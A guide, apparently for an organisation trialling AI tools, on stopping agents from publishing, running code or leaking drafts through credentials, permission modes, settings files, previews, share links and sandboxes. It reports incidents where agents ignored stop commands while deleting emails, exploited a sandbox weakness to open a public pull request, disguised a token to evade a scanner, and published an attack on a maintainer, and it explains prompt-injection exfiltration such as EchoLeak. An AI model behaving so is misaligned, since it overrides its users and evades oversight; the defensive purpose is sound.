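1. Revoke the credential. The service then refuses every request made with it, whatever the tool or the model does. Other credentials keep working.
2. Narrow the scope. The tool keeps its connection but loses the release action, and the colleague whose account it uses can carry on as before. The route stays open if the narrower scope still includes sending, as with gmail.compose. An existing token may also keep its old scope until someone revokes it and connects the tool again.
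3. Lower the role. This is as firm as a narrow scope while it lasts, but it affects everything else the account does. If the account belongs to a colleague who needs to publish, somebody will probably raise the role again, so a separate account is safer. Actions outside the role's limits, such as commenting, may remain possible.
4. Require approval at the destination. WordPress's pending status works this way: according to WordPress's *Post Status*, the post waits for a user with publish_posts. The service does the holding, but the result depends on the approver reading the content. Exempt accounts and changes made after approval can also get through.
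5. Change the tool's setting. Hiding the publish button or choosing a "drafts only" mode prevents ordinary mistakes. The credential can still release content, so an update, a different program with the same token, or an agent that writes its own request to the service can get around the setting.
6. Instruct the model. This leaves every permission in place. In February 2026 Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described an agent that deleted emails despite clear instructions and then ignored her commands to stop, The Decoder reports.

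Where a switch takes effect matters more than its name. WordPress.com's switches for individual actions are in the owner's WordPress.com account, so turning off "publish" there is more like narrowing a permission scope than hiding a button in the AI tool.

These measures may not recall content that the tool has already submitted. A WordPress site stores a scheduled post in its own database and publishes it at the set time without using the token again, so revoking the token or lowering the role doesn't stop it. The newsletter would also stay in the mailing service's queue if the shop owner in the first section disconnected the assistant an hour after scheduling it. Whoever closes a route therefore has to check the destination for scheduled items and cancel each one or return it to draft.

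A token can also still work after a person clicks "disconnect" in an AI tool, because the tool may delete only its own copy while the service continues to accept the token. Removing software from the destination may not end access either. The developer of Agent Abilities for MCP says that uninstalling the plugin does not by itself revoke an agent's access and never removes the dedicated user account that the plugin can create. If that account has an Application Password, the password works until somebody revokes it.

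The owner should revoke access on the service's own page. WordPress shows when and from which IP address each Application Password was last used, and lets the owner revoke one without affecting the others. A "last used" time later than the supposed disconnection means that something still has the password. Some services can't immediately cancel an access token they have already issued, so it may work for another hour or so. The trial shouldn't count the route as closed until a request with the old token has failed.

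### Three incidents and the permissions behind them

In the March 2026 Meta incident described earlier, the agent should not have had permission to post in the internal forum. According to The Decoder, which relies on a report by The Information, an engineer was using the agent to analyse a question that another employee had posted there. The agent needed at most to read the forum for that task, so read-only access would have stopped the post without hindering the work.

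If the agent had been using the engineer's own login, a narrower scope would also have been the least disruptive solution, since lowering the role would have stopped the engineer from posting too. A forum rule that held agents' posts for approval could also have worked. Either measure would have given someone the chance to read the answer before it reached the forum. Neither would have corrected it, so the engineer might still have passed it on, and the colleague who followed it might still have exposed the data.

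OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the second incident, which happened during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to GitHub as a pull request. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was meant to block outside access, then opened a pull request in the contest's public repository. Earlier models had given up on that step.

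GitHub does not accept anonymous pull requests, so the model must have had access to an account there, which OpenAI does not identify. Keeping every credential that could open a pull request out of the model's reach would have prevented the release even after the sandbox failed. A protected branch would not have helped, because the pull request was public before anyone decided whether to merge it. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

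The credential has to be kept out of the sandbox, because a filter that looks for it may not be enough. In another run that OpenAI reports, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, and the model then disguised the token so the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents, and restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

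In the Matplotlib case, the project had an effective gate for the agent's work, but the agent published elsewhere. Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh is one of its maintainers. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, recounts how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, which Shambaugh closed. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* adds that the agent had searched his earlier contributions for material to support a charge of hypocrisy.

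Sources disagree about how far a person directed this. Willison thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded by itself. 404 Media calls it an "alleged AI agent" and points to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where much of the supposed AI activity was clearly human. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. He says he neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, The Decoder reports, and he apologised to Shambaugh. He has an obvious reason to minimise his part. The AI Incident Database's title for *Report 6894* (2026) describes the post as "allegedly" published by the agent.

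Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the code, but they had no control over the agent's blog. If the operator is telling the truth, giving the agent a draft-only account on the blog would have left the post unpublished for him to review. Taking away the agent's right to comment on GitHub would have removed only the link that led Shambaugh to the post. If the operator did direct the attack, restricting the agent would have stopped it from publishing the text, but he could have posted it himself.

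## Settings that let generated commands and code run automatically

A website can refuse a post from an account that lacks permission, but a command on someone's own computer usually runs with all the rights of the logged-in user. Coding agents therefore have their own settings for which commands can run automatically and which need a person's approval. Claude Code, one of the agents compared below, no longer waits for approval by default.

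### How generated text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names an action and its details, such as a command to run or a file to write. The program around the model checks the request against its rules, then runs the action, asks a person to approve it, or refuses. It passes the result back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

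The check is the point in this cycle where something other than the model can stop an action. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, so instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, the file for a project's standing instructions, don't change what the program allows.

Claude Code and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, both use allow, ask and deny rules. If several rules match the same action in Copilot, deny beats ask and ask beats allow, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. If no rule matches, the outcome depends largely on the permission mode, a general setting for how much the agent may do without asking.

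An allow rule usually lets matching actions run without asking for approval. It is easy to mistake for an allowlist, but actions that match no allow rule may still run. In Claude Code's most permissive mode, allow rules have no effect because nearly everything runs anyway.

Command rules also have a weakness because they match a command's wording rather than its effect. The Copilot rule `git push *` covers commands that begin with `git push`, which sends saved changes to a shared repository, but it would not match a script that does the same thing under another name. This is another reason to close a route by withholding the credential.

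### Permission modes in Claude Code and Copilot

The table compares the six modes Anthropic documents for Claude Code with the three a company can choose as Copilot's default. A dash means Copilot's list of default modes has no counterpart.

| What happens to a proposed action | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on most edits, commands and network requests | Manual | Manual |
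| Edits wait until a person approves a plan, but some commands can run during planning | Plan | — |
| Edits inside the project run, as do common file commands such as moving and deleting; most other commands wait | Accept edits | — |
| A second model reviews the action | Auto | Assisted |
| Only actions that need no approval, or that someone approved beforehand, run; the rest fail | Don't ask | — |
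| Nearly everything runs immediately | Bypass permissions | Allow all |

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has used auto mode by default for ordinary sessions in the terminal and in VS Code (Microsoft's code editor). A colleague who installs the agent and starts typing may therefore never see the question that the trial depends on. Confusingly, the value `default` in the settings file means Manual, which is no longer the default.

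The two reviewing models handle doubtful actions differently. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that Copilot's assisted mode, generally available since 26 October 2026, approves actions that a model classifies as clearly safe and leaves the rest to a person. Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action that its model rejects and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. It goes back to asking the person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

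Auto mode's default rules suit software developers better than people who want to hold back a publication. The rules block production deployments and stop Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved. But they let Claude push to any branch in its working repository, including the main one, unless the content breaks another rule. In the charity's communications office, the reviewing model could approve a push to the events site's main branch as routine work, and the new pages would go online. Anthropic suggests that anyone who wants a human checkpoint add an ask rule for the command.

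A person can also leave Manual mode while answering a prompt. Some of Claude Code's command prompts offer the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When Claude presents a finished plan, the first option normally both approves the plan and turns on auto mode. Someone who means to approve one step can end up turning on auto mode for the rest of the session.

Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. The mode still prompts the user before a few actions, including deleting the user's home folder. A user can remove the prompt for such deletions by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

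Unattended runs need a separate check because nobody is there to answer approval prompts. From version 2.1.302, Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in Manual mode and refuse anything that would have needed approval, unless someone has set another mode or approved the action in advance. GitHub (2026) notes in its announcement of managed settings for Copilot's cloud agent that the company-wide ban on skipping prompts does not apply to this agent, which works on a remote machine. The ban covers only programs that a person operates directly.

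### Which settings file wins

A colleague can set Manual mode on their own machine and still get something else, because several files can set the same option. Anthropic ranks Claude Code's sources from strongest to weakest:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation sends to its staff's machines.
2. Options typed when starting the program.
3. Local settings, one person's exceptions for one project.
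4. Project settings, which travel with the project's files.
5. User settings, one person's preferences for all their work.

A project's settings file therefore overrides the preferences of the person who opens the project. Claude Code makes an exception for its two most permissive review settings, auto and bypass, so a project file cannot start a session in either mode. It can still start one in accept-edits mode, even if the user had chosen Manual.

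Permission rules work differently because Claude Code merges them from all levels. An allow rule that a colleague once saved in the project still applies alongside the organisation's rules. To prevent this, an administrator can set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules outside the managed file. That includes deny and ask rules, so the administrator first has to copy any worth keeping into the managed file.

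Managed settings can also conflict with each other. An organisation can deliver them from Anthropic's servers, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose the charity's IT volunteer puts a file on each laptop that denies `git push`. If a manager later uses the online console, which ranks higher, to choose a standard model for everyone, the ban on pushing lapses even though the file hasn't changed. Claude Code shows no warning, but its `/status` command lists the sources it skipped. An administrator can avoid the problem by setting the highest-ranked source to merge with the others.

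Copilot's managed file likewise overrides the files users edit themselves, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Copilot fetches the file at sign-in and refreshes it hourly, so a new restriction can take about an hour to reach users who are already signed in.

A company can let individual teams replace some of its settings, and someone in several teams gets the least restrictive of those teams' values (GitHub, 2026). Adding a colleague to a strict "AI trial" team may therefore change nothing if they also belong to a more permissive developers' team. The ban on bypass mode is safer because the strictest value applies, so no team can lift the ban once any layer has set it.

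### Policies that fail without a warning

A policy can also fail because of a mistake in its settings file. On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by a consultancy that sells this kind of work, quotes GitHub's reason that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". JSON is the text format of these files, and one missing comma can make a whole file unreadable to the program. The program may then use its defaults, and the agent looks the same to its user, while an administrator who opens the file still sees the rule in it.

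An unsupported setting is harder to notice because the file is correct. In VS Code, Copilot's detailed allow, ask and deny rules apply only to sessions that use the Agent Host component. A deny rule can therefore work for one colleague and do nothing for another using the same editor with a different type of session. A validator can find errors in a file, but it can't show that every machine received it. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that when a company distributes the policy as a file, machines without it have no restriction.

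Vendors have started to make their tools fail closed on some of these errors. If Copilot's command-line program finds a value it doesn't recognise in the setting that bans bypass mode, it logs the problem and applies the ban. Claude Code refuses to start if it can't parse a managed settings file. If someone mistypes a setting that has only one restrictive value, recent versions of Claude Code assume that value.

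Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox settings could make Claude Code discard almost all of those settings, so a typo in one restriction could remove others that were correct.

If an administrator restricts a managed settings file so that an ordinary user's programs cannot read it, and no other managed source supplies a policy, Claude Code starts every session without that file's rules. Someone has to check `/status` or run the diagnostic command, `claude doctor`, to see the failure.

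### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways Claude Code could run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer could download a repository to review a colleague's proposed change. Its settings file could contain a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment. When the developer opened the folder, Claude Code would read the project's settings during start-up and run the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

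Anthropic fixed the fault in all three cases by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to be as cautious about opening a project or loading its settings as they would be about a request from the internet.

The cases also show that a settings file can trigger actions, just as a program can. An agent that is only allowed to edit files might write such a file, so Claude Code has special rules for writing to its own settings and to a list of other sensitive files. One of these files is `.bashrc`, which can run commands each time the user opens a terminal window. The rules don't apply in bypass mode.

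### Output that other software runs

Other software can run generated content after the agent has finished, and the agent's permission prompts don't cover that. Text that is harmless in one program can run as code in another. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the underlying weakness improper output handling. An application has this weakness if it passes a model's output to another component without first checking it or making it safe for that component.

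When an agent pushes a commit (a saved set of changes), it can automatically start tests and other scripts on a build server. The tests may run the generated code there with keys that the agent never had on the laptop. Some repositories also have bots that read comments, so commenting `/deploy` can put a new version online. Claude Code's auto mode blocks such comments by default, along with changes to build files that would send secrets elsewhere or widen what a deployment publishes. A model makes these decisions and can get them wrong, and they cover only actions that pass through Claude Code. Switching off the build trigger for the trial repository prevents pushes from starting builds, whichever agent is used.

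Mistakes in generated code can cause serious damage even without an attacker. In December 2025, agents' code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of a tool at Amazon Web Services, according to The Decoder.

Spreadsheet programs can also run content. Suppose an assistant sorts a thousand customer comments into a CSV file, a plain-text format for tables. If a comment begins with an equals sign, the spreadsheet program may treat it as a formula when somebody opens the file. Most formulas only calculate, but some can fetch data from a web address or copy in the contents of other cells. A reviewer can open the file in a text editor first, or import every column as text. If the assistant regularly produces such files, the program that writes them should mark entries that begin with an equals sign as text.

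A generated web page may contain scripts, which the browser runs when the reviewer opens the page. If the page is on the organisation's website and the reviewer is logged in as an administrator, a script may be able to act with the administrator's rights, for example by submitting a form that publishes another page. Reading the page's source in a text editor doesn't run the script. To see the layout, the reviewer can use a separate browser profile with no logins and no network connection.

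### What the approval figures measure

Approval prompts are the usual protection against unwanted execution inside the agent. The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, mentioned earlier, doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that people mistakenly approve. Suppose people approved 930 of 1,000 requests, and 20 of the 1,000 were harmful. They could have approved none of the 20, all of them, or any number in between. As long as no more than 7% of requests are harmful, a 93% approval rate is consistent with any miss rate from zero to 100%. To find the real rate, someone would have to review the requests and judge which ones deserved a refusal.

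Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Its usage data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, which could be a sign of fatigue, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may have shifted their attention from individual steps to the overall direction of the task. Anthropic thinks this approach is also fallible, because the user has to notice when the agent goes off course.

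Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system to limit what commands can reach. Commands can write inside the project but have no network access by default, so the agent can run most of them without asking. Permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure doesn't directly measure harm avoided, but a person who would have seen 100 prompts now sees about 16 and can give each one more thought.

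The third figure is auto mode's catch rate of about 83% for overeager actions. The reviewing model also wrongly blocks some harmless commands, but only about 0.4% of them. If an agent attempted 1,000 commands and ten were overeager, the reviewer would on average stop about eight of those ten and let two through, and it would also stop about four harmless ones. The 83% measures accuracy, unlike the 93%. Anthropic publishes no matching catch rate for people, so these figures don't show whether the automated reviewer does better or worse than a person clicking through prompts.

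Some prompts seem worth keeping because a person often knows things that no rule contains, such as that the board has not yet approved the annual report. A prompt is also little burden when it appears rarely and concerns something important, such as a push to a public site. Copilot's managed ask rules are designed for this. They require a new approval every time, even in bypass mode or after an earlier approval.

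Approval prompts are much weaker as a general safeguard. They work only if the person can understand the request, and Anthropic does not expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork. A prompt may also show a command without its consequences. For example, "Run the build script" looks the same whether the script makes a private preview or publishes the site. The person may also have been deceived already, as in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted request, where the employee wanted the command to run.

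A trial can therefore use approval prompts for the few actions that release content, as long as the reviewer sees the finished text before answering. All other actions need a technical limit.

### The inbox agent that ignored its instructions

Some people skip both prompts and limits and just tell the agent what not to do. Summer Yue of Meta did this with an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. As described earlier, the agent deleted emails anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her report is one person's account of one failure, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way. It does show that an agent can delete emails despite a clear instruction from someone who works on AI safety.

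Her instruction did not remove the agent's permission to delete messages. With read-only access to the mailbox, the agent could have suggested which messages to remove, but she would have had to delete them herself. Her commands to stop had the same weakness, since they were also text that the model could follow or ignore. A reliable way to stop the agent has to work outside the model, such as closing the program or revoking its access to the mailbox.

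According to Anthropic's documentation, an instruction can lose its effect during a long Claude Code session. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, auto mode's reviewing model treats this as a reason to block a push. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The reviewing model rereads it from the conversation at each check, so the block can be lost if the program shortens the conversation and removes the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

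### Switching off automatic execution

The order of these steps matters, because a setting made in one place may not apply in another.

1. List every place where the agent can run, including the terminal, the code editor, the desktop app, cloud sessions and the build server. Note the version in each, since the defaults have changed between versions.
2. Pause the software that acts on the agent's output, such as automatic builds, folder watchers and scheduled tasks. This comes before any test of the agent, because a test file could otherwise start them.
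3. Read an unfamiliar project's settings and hooks in a text editor before opening the project in the agent.
4. Ban the permissive modes in the managed settings. In Claude Code, set both `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` and `permissions.disableAutoMode` to `"disable"`. In Copilot, set the first of these to `"disable"` and `permissions.disableAssistedPermissionsMode` to `true`. Copilot needs both because, as GitHub's documentation explains, neither ban includes the other.
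5. Choose Manual as the starting mode. For unattended work in Claude Code, choose "don't ask", which refuses whatever nobody has approved in advance.
6. Delete old allow rules, and add deny rules for commands that push, publish or send. If several people share the project, restrict Claude Code to the managed rules.
7. Restart the agent and confirm that the policy has loaded. In Claude Code, `/status` shows which managed source is in force and `claude doctor` lists any entries it dropped. For Copilot, run the validator and then check the mode in a new session on each machine.
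8. Ask the agent to run a harmless command that should need approval, such as creating an empty file, and then one that a deny rule should block. The first should wait for an answer and the second should fail. Repeat this after every update, and in every place on the list from step 1.

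## Content that leaves through previews, remote images and shared pages

Even if an AI tool can't publish, send or run anything, its output can leave the trial when somebody displays it. A browser showing a draft may fetch an image from another company's server, and a chat program may fetch a linked page to build a preview. Share links, synchronised folders and automatic meeting notes can also expose a draft to outsiders without anyone deciding to publish it.

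### How displaying a draft can send data

A web address can carry data as well as a destination. If an address ends in `?name=Maria`, requesting it sends the name to the server. Websites commonly record the addresses people request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), and a program can make the request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link.

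This can happen by accident. Suppose the charity's assistant drafts a thank-you letter from an old mailing template, and the header image's URL includes the donor's email address so that the mailing service can record who opened the letter. When a reviewer opens the draft with images on, the mailing service receives the donor's email address, even though nobody has sent the letter.

Content can also leak through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The instructions lead the model to put private data into a URL in its answer. Microsoft (2025) counts this kind of injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to it.

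Link previews carry the same risk as clicks because they make the same type of request, as PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains. Slack previews links by default, including those that apps post, according to Slack documentation quoted in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Using a private channel that only reviewers can see therefore doesn't prevent the request. If opening the link triggers an action, such as confirming a booking, the preview may trigger it too.

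### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, its answer could include an image address carrying internal data. Displaying the answer would then send the data out without the employee clicking anything.

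Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers before Aim published the research on 11 June, and said that the flaw had affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the flaw a real-world exploit but also reports no evidence that anyone used it outside research. The flaw proves that this route existed in a widely used product, but there is no known case of anyone losing data through it.

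Copilot already had several protections, including a content security policy. A website sends this set of rules to the browser with a page to specify where the page may load images, scripts and other material from. For instance, the rule `img-src 'self'` limits images to the page's own site. Copilot's policy blocked images from unknown servers, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses. The browser contacted only the Teams service, which passed the request on to the outside address.

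As with Anthropic's allowlist for Claude Cowork, the weak point was a permitted address. The Next Web describes the same weakness in SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw reported in June 2026, where a policy that trusted all of Bing would have let the data out. Microsoft fixed this flaw too before any known misuse. A content security policy should therefore allow as few addresses as possible and exclude any service that fetches other addresses on request.

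Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating outside email from internal documents in the material the model receives, though they concede that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Another recommendation is to filter incoming text for planted instructions. Copilot's first protection did this, but the EchoLeak email got past it.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A filter for suspicious wording is probabilistic, while refusing to load remote images is deterministic because it works however persuasive the planted instruction is. Microsoft blocked remote images in Bing Chat with a content security policy in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

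For an office trial, the simplest deterministic defence is to read the output in a plain-text editor. The editor fetches nothing and shows the full address of each image and link, so the reviewer can see what a browser would have requested. The reviewer can then check the layout with the network off and the approved images saved on the computer.

A website's content security policy has no effect on drafts in a mailbox, so blocking remote images there requires the mail program's own setting. The policy also doesn't affect previews that a chat company builds on its servers, or stop a person from clicking a link.

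Link previews in chat apps have their own settings. An app that posts to Slack can turn previews off by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each message, as Willison (2024) notes, citing the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The connector's developer must include these settings, and they don't apply if a colleague pastes the same link into another message. In OpenClaw, the agent program described earlier, the Telegram connection has a `linkPreview` setting, which PromptArmor found was unsafe by default. Setting it to false stopped data from reaching PromptArmor's test site.

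ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web has already recorded that exact address. An address containing one user's private data is unlikely to be in the index. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user before loading it. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because frequent warnings teach people to click through them. The check covers only data carried in the address and doesn't test whether the page itself is trustworthy.

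A stricter option, described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off agent mode and may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary answers. Its limits matter for a trial:

- A user with a personal account can turn it off for a single chat.
- In a workspace that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app.
- It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
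- It doesn't change memory, the use of chats for training, or the ability to share a conversation.

A colleague can therefore have Lockdown Mode on and still make a draft public with the Share button.

### What a share link makes public

Anyone with a shared link from a personal ChatGPT account can open the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. The owner can't restrict the link to named people or set an expiry date. The page can include the conversation history, images and uploaded files, so a colleague who shares a link to show one paragraph may also reveal an uploaded donor list. Sharing a single answer avoids this where ChatGPT offers the choice.

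A personal link shows the conversation as it stood when the owner created or last updated the link. Links from a managed workspace open only for members of that workspace. OpenAI's help pages conflict on whether workspace links also show messages added later. The general page says they can, while the *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says later messages stay out until somebody updates the link. During a trial, it is safer to assume that colleagues can read later messages.

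Deleting a ChatGPT conversation removes its share link, but not a copy that a recipient has already continued in their own account. Scheduled tasks have their own share links, and deleting the conversation behind a task pauses the task but leaves its link working. That link reveals the task's full instructions, and a chat program may show its title in a preview. Locking a chat doesn't close its link either. The list under Settings, Data controls, Shared links shows both conversation and task links and lets the owner delete them.

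Claude's links work much like personal ChatGPT links. They show every message up to the moment of sharing and any documents or small apps Claude made in the chat. OKDiario's *Hundreds of private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, attached files and raw connector data stay hidden, but anything Claude repeated from them remains visible. Team and Enterprise accounts can share only within their own organisation.

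### Shared chats in search results and public feeds

In August 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. OpenAI soon withdrew the feature responsible, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*. AI Toolbox's *How to Share a ChatGPT Conversation Safely* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, adds that the users had chosen an option to make their chats discoverable. OpenAI now says it doesn't intend search engines to list shared pages, but anyone with a link can still forward it.

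In June 2025, some users of Meta's AI app seemed to think that the Share button saved a chat privately, when it could post the chat to the app's public Discover feed, as Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported. The posts included medical information and legal problems. Meta had said at launch that nothing would reach the feed unless the user chose to post it, Thurrott notes, and a spokesperson pointed out that posting took several steps. But a user could choose to post and complete those steps while misunderstanding what the button did.

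Meta then added a warning to "avoid sharing personal or sensitive information". Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* (2025) reported that the feed also seemed to show fewer text conversations, though it was unclear whether the change was permanent. In early July, the Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025) still called for a clearer design. As of June 2025, users could make all their earlier public prompts private through a menu, but this may have changed since. Anyone using the app today can check whether shared prompts are visible to others by sharing a harmless one and looking for it from a second account.

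The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found at least 200 shared Claude chats through Google, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Anthropic said that nobody could guess or discover the links unless users shared them. Google replied that site owners control whether search engines list their pages.

IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google*, drawing on WIRED, reports that Anthropic's site used robots.txt, a file that tells search engines which pages not to visit. A search engine can still list such a page if it finds the address on another website. Keeping a page out of the results requires a "noindex" tag, which the shared chats lacked. The search engine must also be allowed to visit the page so that it can read the tag.

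By 27 July the Google search no longer returned the same results, but Black Enterprise's *Claude's AI Chats Made Public In Google Search Results, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that existing links still opened for anyone who had them.

### Copies in folders, meeting notes and memory

A synchronised folder copies each new file to a cloud service and then to every computer that shares the folder. If the charity's two agency designers have access, they may receive a draft seconds after the assistant saves it. Deleting the file usually removes it from their folders, but the service may keep earlier versions and the designers may have made their own copies. The trial's files should be kept in a folder that isn't synchronised. Some computers also synchronise the desktop and documents folders, so these need checking.

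Meeting software can release a draft during the review. An automatic note-taker in a video meeting may send its summary to everyone invited. If staff read the assistant's drafts aloud in that meeting, people who didn't attend may receive quotations from text the staff rejected. The organiser can turn the note-taker off or limit the summary to the reviewers.

Product memory carries details from one conversation into later ones. If a colleague tests the assistant with an invented ticket price, the assistant might use that price in a reply to a real customer a week later. Deleting the test conversation may not delete the saved detail. A separate trial account with memory turned off prevents this, provided nobody uses that account for ordinary work.

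### Exposure to the vendor

Exposing text to the vendor of a hosted tool is different from releasing it to the public, because the vendor's contract and settings limit what its staff may do with the text, and a stranger with a share link has no such obligations. The people running the trial need to find out how long the vendor keeps the text, who may read it and whether the vendor may train models on it before they decide whether the vendor's servers count as inside the trial.

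Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in a personal ChatGPT account leaves every share link working, so a chat that the vendor never trains on can still be public. Deleting a share link doesn't remove the conversation from the account.

### Checking the settings from outside

The account that created a draft can always see it, so checking from that account doesn't show what others can see. A private browser window with no login shows what a stranger would see, and a second account outside the organisation shows what a logged-in outsider would see. The checks below use harmless text containing an unusual, easily recognised phrase.

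| Setting | What it controls | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Data controls → Shared links | Who can open shared chats and tasks | Open the link logged out. A workspace link should fail, and so should any link after deletion |
| Meta AI: visibility of public prompts | Whether earlier posts remain public | Look for the test prompt in the feed and on the profile from the second account |
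| Chat app: link previews | Whether the chat service fetches linked pages | Have the tool post a link to a test page. The second account should see no preview, and the page's server log should show no request |
| Mail program: remote images | Whether opening a message contacts other servers | Send a message with a test image to the second account and open it. The image should stay blank and its server should log no request |
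| Website: content security policy | Where the browser may load images and scripts from | Open a test page logged out, with an image from an unlisted address. The browser's developer tools should report that it blocked the image |
| Shared folder: access list | Who receives synchronised files | Open the folder's link logged out, then from the second account. Both attempts should fail |
| Meeting software: summary recipients | Who receives automatic notes | Invite the second account to a short test meeting and see whether a summary arrives |
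| AI tool: memory | Whether details carry over to later sessions | A second account can't show this. Ask about the test phrase in a new chat on the trial account |
| AI tool: training and retention | What the vendor may keep and use | No outside account can show this. Read the contract and the settings |

For previews and images, the server log is better evidence than the screen, because a program can fetch an address and then display nothing.

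## Building a contained environment

In a sandbox, the tool can reach nothing until the people running the trial open a path for it. This makes it more likely to block routes that nobody thought of, which closing known routes one at a time would leave open. This approach suits tools that run on a machine the organisation controls, or in a vendor's sandbox whose settings it can change. Many office tools offer neither option, so the organisation has to replace the services around them with stand-ins.

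### Four limits and what each prevents

A sandbox can limit four things:

- Files. The tool sees only the folders that somebody has shared with it. An assistant with access to one trial folder can't quote the donor list or overwrite the annual report.
- Processes. Generated code can't inspect or control the other programs on the computer, such as a browser in which a colleague has logged in to the website.
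- Network. Generated code can connect only to permitted addresses, so it can't post a page or upload a file anywhere else.
- Credentials. Passwords and tokens stay outside, so generated code can't log in to a service even if it can reach it.

The limits back each other up. If the network limit has a hole, the file limit determines how much can leave through it.

Each limit also has openings that the vendor or the user left on purpose. The software company Docker makes a sandbox for coding agents that shows where these openings tend to be. The agent has full administrator rights inside a small virtual machine, but can reach only what the user shares from outside it. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a sandbox started without extra options blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them and holds only the credentials the user supplies. It also lets the agent read, change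 and delete everything in the user's current folder.

That folder contains the user's real files, and the agent's changes appear in it immediately. Some files in a software project run automatically during ordinary work, including build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks (commands that start when a programmer saves or fetches changes). A colleague who opens the project after the session may therefore run generated code outside the sandbox without reading it. Git hooks don't appear in the usual list of changes, so Docker advises checking them separately. The `--clone` option suits a trial better because it shares the repository as read-only and gives the agent a private copy to edit, so nothing reaches the working files until a person moves it there.

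File limits can also fail on symbolic links, which are files that point to another file, possibly in a different folder. If the software checks only that the link is inside the permitted folder, the agent can follow it to a file outside. Anthropic warns other developers to check where a link leads before deciding whether to allow it.

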